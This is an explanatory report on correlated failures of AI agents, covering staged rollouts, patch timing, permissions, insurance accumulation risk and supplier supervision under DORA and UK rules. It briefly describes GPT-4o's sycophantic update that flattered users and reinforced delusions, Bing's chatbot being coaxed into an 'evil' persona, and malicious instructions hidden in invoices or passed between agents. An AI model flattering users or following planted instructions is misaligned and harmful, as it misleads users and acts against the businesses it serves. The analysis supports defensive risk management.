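In a staged rollout, a vendor sends an update to a small share of users first and to the rest only if nothing breaks. This limits a failure only if the fault appears before everyone has the update. For example, a vendor whose invoice agent has 100,000 customers might send each update to 1% of them, extend it to 10% a day later, and send it to everyone a day after that. If an update crashes agents immediately, the vendor stops after the first step and only 1,000 customers lose their agents. If the fault takes 36 hours to appear, 10,000 customers have the update by then.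 If it takes three days, all 100,000 do.

In a staged rollout, a vendor can catch faults that take longer to appear by waiting longer between stages, and rarer faults by starting with a larger group. If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a first group of 100 has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. With 1,000 customers the chance is 63%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. The first group also has to resemble the rest of the customers. If it consists of volunteers with simple settings, it could miss a fault that only a hospital's settings trigger, however long the vendor waits.

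An agent that misreads invoices keeps working, so the problem is harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an update raises the share of invoices the agent gets wrong from 1% to 2%. Someone would have to check about 2,300 invoices from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. A furniture maker with 500 invoices a month would need more than four months to check the new version. The vendor could do it in a day if each of the 1,000 customers in the first group checked three invoices and reported the results.

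Releasing updates in stages limits only the harm that arrives in an update, so it doesn't help with a data center outage or a flaw that every version already contains. It may also fail against attackers who take over a supplier's release system, since they can publish to everyone at once.

### When the update is a security patch

Rolling out a security patch gradually is dangerous because customers who don't have it yet remain exposed. Sending it to 1% of customers first can also increase the danger to the rest, because attackers can compare the patched version with the old one to find the flaw.

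Let h be the chance per day that attackers break into an unpatched organization, and f the chance that the patch itself is faulty. If a break-in costs B and an outage costs O, waiting a day for others to test the patch is worthwhile when

hB < fO

Suppose one patch in 500 is faulty, any fault would show within a day, and a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage. Waiting a day to install the patch then makes sense only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The chance may well be that low before anyone has a working attack, but it can rise far higher once attackers start scanning the whole internet, as they did within days of Log4Shell's disclosure.

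The formula applies to a single organization. For society as a whole, there is reason to wait slightly longer before patching than the formula gives, because a faulty patch stops all its users at once, while break-ins may be spread over weeks. This reason no longer holds if the unpatched flaw lets a worm spread or one attacker reach thousands of organizations in a day.

Operators can shorten the stages of a rollout instead of skipping them. If a supplier sends a patch to 1% of customers, to 10% an hour later, and to everyone three hours after that, the last group waits four hours. If each unpatched organization has a 0.02% daily risk of a break-in, about one in 30,000 would be broken into during that wait. An hour would be enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost immediately.

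They can also patch the most exposed machines first, such as gateways that anyone on the internet can reach. Sometimes they can block an attack before installing the patch. The Firecracker flaw that AWS fixed in April 2026 affected only users of an optional feature, so anyone who didn't need it could turn it off and take their time testing the patch. Copy Fail was harder to avoid because the flaw was in the Linux kernel.

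### Limiting the damage inside each organization

Customers have measures of their own, and each deals with only some kinds of failure.

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | Bad or malicious new releases | Flaws in the pinned version, and outages |
| Narrow permissions | What a misled or hijacked agent can do | Harm within the permitted actions, and outages |
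| Returning to the last good version | Faulty updates that someone notices | Older flaws, and actions the agent has already taken |
| Switching to another provider | An outage at the first provider, or the loss of its model | Errors both models make, and failures of shared suppliers |
| Switching to people | Most technical failures | Work beyond what staff can handle, and errors nobody notices |

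#### Pinned versions

A pinned program stays on one exact version until its owner changes it. A less strict rule is to wait until a new version has been public for a day before installing it. PyPI and LiteLLM removed the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 within about three hours, so this rule would have blocked both. But the rule depends on other people installing new versions sooner. If every user had waited a day, the crash that exposed the March attack would have come a day later, unless a scanner had caught the malware first.

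Customers can also pin a hosted model if its developer offers fixed versions, but the developer decides how long to keep each one running. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that retiring a widely used model can change the risks of many businesses at once. Customers who pinned the same version to avoid a sudden change may then all have to switch to another by the same date.

#### Narrow permissions

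The furniture maker could let its agent pay only suppliers already in the ledger, and no more than $20,000 a day without a clerk's approval. A misread invoice or a hidden instruction could then cost it at most $20,000 a day. But if 10,000 companies set the same limit and their agents shared the same flaw, together they could still lose $200 million in a day.

Removing an ability also protects for longer than watching for its misuse. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, detection loses its value as attackers become more capable, while removing a dangerous ability keeps working. If an agent has no way to delete the company's ledger, even a cleverer malicious email can't trick it into doing so. The protection ends if an attacker escapes the sandbox or an administrator restores the permission for convenience, just as LiteLLM relaxed its release rule shortly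 before the October attack.

#### Going back, and falling back

A company can restore the last good version only if it has a copy that still works with its current data. If an update has converted the ledger to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it, so someone has to test the rollback before an emergency.

Organizations also need to rehearse their fallback procedures. Suppose the furniture maker's agent normally handles 200 invoices a day and its clerks can manage 20. After a three-day outage, 540 invoices are waiting. If the restored agent can process 300 a day and 200 new ones arrive each day, it needs more than five days to clear the backlog. A rehearsal would show whether the clerks can manage 20 a day and which suppliers they should pay first.

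British financial firms must already set a limit on the disruption each important service can tolerate and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. *The AI Resilience Gap* warns that limits measured in hours of downtime will miss many AI failures. It gives the example of a lender whose model keeps scoring applications on time but makes worse decisions because the lender's customers have changed since the model was built. The paper recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a service can become before it counts as having failed.

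The furniture maker might stop its agent whenever a weekly check of 100 invoices finds at least four errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would stop the agent needlessly in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 6%, the rule would stop the agent in the first week about 86% of the time.

### Why insurers can't pool a shared loss

Companies can insure some of the loss that remains. An insurer with many customers whose losses are independent can predict a year's claims closely, so it needs little money beyond the premiums. It loses this advantage when it faces accumulation risk, which is exposure to many policyholders claiming for the same event.

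Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million when its agent fails. Expected claims are $100 million a year, or $10,000 per company, regardless of which systems the companies share. Suppose also that the insurer must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and that investors want a return of 8% a year on the extra money it sets aside.

| How the companies' agents fail | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Extra money set aside | Yearly price per company |
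|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $127 million | $27 million | $10,200 |
| In ten equal groups, one for each supplier | $1 billion | $900 million | $17,200 |
| All together | $10 billion | $9.9 billion | $89,200 |

Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million. An insurer can lower the price by pooling the risk with unrelated ones, such as storm damage, but only if the shared loss is small compared with everything else it insures.

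The prices also suggest that insurers could encourage diversity through discounts. A company gains little from choosing a less common supplier, but its insurer benefits from a more varied group of customers and could pass on part of the saving. To offer such discounts, the insurer has to know which suppliers each customer's agents depend on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says nobody systematically tracks what share of agents rely on the same models, clouds and tools.

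### Three sources of accumulation

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* traces accumulation to single points of failure, correlation and interaction between agents, which it calls systemic risk. It says the three largest cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of model use. It describes the 80% figure in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the business market for model access. These are different measures, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many customers would fail together.

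The paper also counts shared flaws as single points of failure. A vulnerability that could expose customer data affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

A court ruling that widens companies' liability could cause correlated losses by raising the cost of claims against businesses that have no software in common. According to the paper, unexpected legal changes helped bring liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Correlated losses could also come from attacks that work on every developer's models and from malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks by July 2026, but none had caused a major loss.

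The paper gives a small example of systemic risk. In early 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, and this unplanned feedback loop made the persona easier to bring out again. By the paper's estimate, no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among multiple agents full-time.

#### Reasons to expect less correlation

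The paper gives two reasons why one provider's failure might affect fewer customers than its market share suggests. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, such as small fast models and slower reasoning models. Most application developers also keep a backup with another provider.

Both reasons have limits. Different model families may misread different invoices, but they can still have outages at the same time, as Anthropic's newest and older models did on September 3. A backup doesn't help when nobody notices that an answer is wrong.

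The paper also argues that AI technology changes so quickly that hidden flaws have less time to accumulate, whereas the dangers of a toxic chemical can go undiscovered for decades. This is more convincing for models than for the software underneath them. The kernel flaw behind PwnEscape dated from 2008, and AI agents were still running on kernels that contained it in 2026. Frequent releases also create more opportunities to introduce new faults.

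### What policies cover and exclude

Insurers mostly cover AI agents unintentionally, through older policies that cover an agent's mistakes without mentioning AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that this "silent coverage" made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. Insurers haven't set a price for this risk and can't easily see how much of it they hold.

Many insurers are now excluding generative AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses from January 2026 that let American insurers remove it from general liability policies. Large insurers, including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators had approved more than 80% of such exclusions by the time of the paper. The standard definition of generative AI covers any trained system that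 creates content, so the exclusion applies equally to an image generator and an agent that makes payments.

A few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. The policies can cover invented answers, data leaks, copyright claims and damage to a company's reputation. The largest users would need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

Even in this coverage, insurers set low limits and exclude large outages at model providers to avoid covering the worst shared failures. The paper recommends that insurers go further for now and exclude any loss caused by a failure of the provider's model. That protects the insurer from 10,000 claims at once but leaves customers uninsured against one of the main dangers of a shared model.

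The cause of a loss may also be hard to establish. If the furniture maker's agent pays the wrong company, the model may have misread the invoice, or the furniture maker may have given the agent bad instructions. Under such an exclusion, the insurer would pay only in the second case. According to the paper, it is often impossible to tell which happened without detailed logs.

Insurers and customers may also dispute how many losses occurred. Suppose an agent makes 300 wrong payments of $5,000 each, and the policy pays up to $1 million per loss after the customer covers the first $10,000. If each payment counts as a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss, it pays $1 million. With larger losses, counting them separately can favor the customer, because the limit then applies to each. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one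 event or two. The paper suggests that policies specify whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

### What the insurers propose

The paper argues that insurers could offer coverage in the billions by 2030 if they cooperated. They would share data on incidents and near misses, and risk modelers would estimate the losses from specific catastrophes, including those expected once in 100 or 250 years. The paper recommends that the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority help develop these scenarios, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee has also urged. It predicts that governments will provide most of the money for disasters beyond the low tens of billions of dollars.

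It also proposes tools for limiting failures across many organizations. The usual defenses, such as capping requests or switching to a smaller model, mostly manage one organization's workload. The proposed tools are standard ways to spread demand among providers when one fails, firewalls that stop malicious instructions from passing between companies, and circuit breakers that slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally. A trading limit had a similar purpose in Kohli's simulated market. But a circuit breaker that can stop thousands of companies' agents is a new shared component, and a false alarm could cause a widespread outage.

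Insurers have helped to make new technology safer before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical equipment. In 1996 it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when wiring sparks dangerously, and American building codes later required them. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other changes may explain part of that fall. The precedent shows that insurers can pay for useful safety research, but they may not be able to keep up with AI agents, which change much faster than electrical wiring.

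### Supervising the suppliers

Supervisors can examine a supplier on behalf of all its customers. The EU and the UK both allow this for suppliers that many financial firms depend on.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Main law | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
| Who chooses the suppliers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
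| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their defenses and supervise their suppliers. The European authorities designated the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. They include the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025). When designating a supplier, the authorities consider its importance to the financial system, its part in essential activities and whether customers have alternatives.

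OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list of designated suppliers. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in the future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). A lead overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and issue recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances.

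In Britain, regulators began overseeing AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on July 13, 2026. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury Committee had asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). By early December the Treasury had designated the cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

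Companies designated as critical third parties must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and customers during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists further duties that regulators can impose, including scenario tests, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. British regulators can also make and enforce rules for these companies, according to the Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

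Under both regimes, banks remain responsible for their own suppliers, and their duties cover AI even though its developers are not on the lists. *The AI Resilience Gap* explains that DORA treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other technology, and that British firms must include AI in their resilience planning. The paper suggests that many firms probably don't, because one department checks whether a model is accurate and fair while another plans for outages, and the two rarely share a list of what the firm uses.

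### What designation misses

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a regulated firm may not know the risks in its own AI, because a supplier may keep them confidential or be unaware of them, and because some appear only when several suppliers' products work together. They propose keeping the main responsibility with the firm but giving its suppliers duties that match what each supplier knows and controls. Microsoft, which would face such duties, helped fund the research.

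Supervising large suppliers directly would close part of this gap, but only for suppliers on the lists. A-Team Insight gives the example of the network company Cloudflare, which the EU did not designate. In December 2025 an outage affected about a quarter of Cloudflare's web traffic, and some crypto-trading venues were temporarily unreachable. Neither regime is designed for a free library such as Log4j, which organizations use without a contract with its maintainers.

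The British regime also covers only a supplier's systemic services to the financial sector, so designating Google's cloud company need not bring its Gemini models under supervision. Outside finance, a furniture maker or a hospital benefits only if the supplier makes the same improvements for all its customers. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited, because the Dora list covers American companies partly through their EU subsidiaries.

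Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains that Britain takes about six months from the first recommendation to designate a critical third party. That is tolerable for data centers, since banks rarely move out of one quickly, but an AI tool could become popular and suffer a serious attack in less time.

Suppliers are also only part of the problem, since third parties caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That share doesn't measure the damage, and one supplier's failure may affect far more people than a failure inside one bank.

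Designating a supplier doesn't reduce the number of firms that depend on it. Designation can make the supplier less likely to fail or quicker to recover, but a failure would still affect all its customers. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a limit on dependence, which would reduce the number of firms affected. In their model, firms have too little reason to limit their own dependence, because each pays for prevention while others receive part of the benefit.

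Better information would help supervisors judge when a limit is worthwhile. From 2027, British financial firms must report more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters. Regulators could use these reports to find shared dependencies that no single firm can see, provided the firms also name their suppliers' suppliers.

### Whether oversight could increase sameness

Oversight could strengthen the market position of the suppliers it covers. A bank's purchasing manager may find it easier to justify a supplier that three regulators examine than a smaller rival that none does. The minister responsible for the British regime wrote that designation implies no judgment about a supplier's quality, security or reliability, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Buyers may still treat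 designation as a mark of approval. An official at the Paris conference said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the EU regime. This suggests they see some advantage in it, though they may just prefer one overseer to questions from hundreds of banks.

Costs could have the opposite effect, because only designated suppliers have the new duties and smaller rivals avoid the expense. British regulators are still deciding how to recover the cost of oversight and have asked for data on suppliers' income from systemic services, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Fees would slightly favor diversity if the largest suppliers paid the most. Under a general levy on banks, however, a bank that used a smaller supplier would help pay for overseeing the dominant ones.

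A common compliance standard can lead companies to buy the same product. If every auditor expects a particular kind of security sensor, companies may choose the best-known one because no auditor will question it. Insurers still have a reason to want a common standard, because it makes court rulings on what counts as reasonable care more predictable. A standard could therefore reduce correlated legal losses while increasing correlated technical ones.

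How a standard is written affects this risk, because a standard that measures results lets companies meet it with different products. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* illustrates this by contrasting asking whether a car has brakes with measuring its stopping distance. Of the standards the paper compares, ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets general management duties and doesn't mention invented answers. AIUC-1 names specific safeguards against them, requires products to pass tests and changes every quarter. The paper discloses that its lead author works for the company that maintains AIUC-1.

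General duties leave companies more freedom to differ, but they give an auditor little to check. Tests of results are more useful, but vendors may all tune their products to the same test and miss whatever it leaves out. Auditors could reduce that danger by keeping some test cases secret, changing them often and drawing them from each customer's own work.
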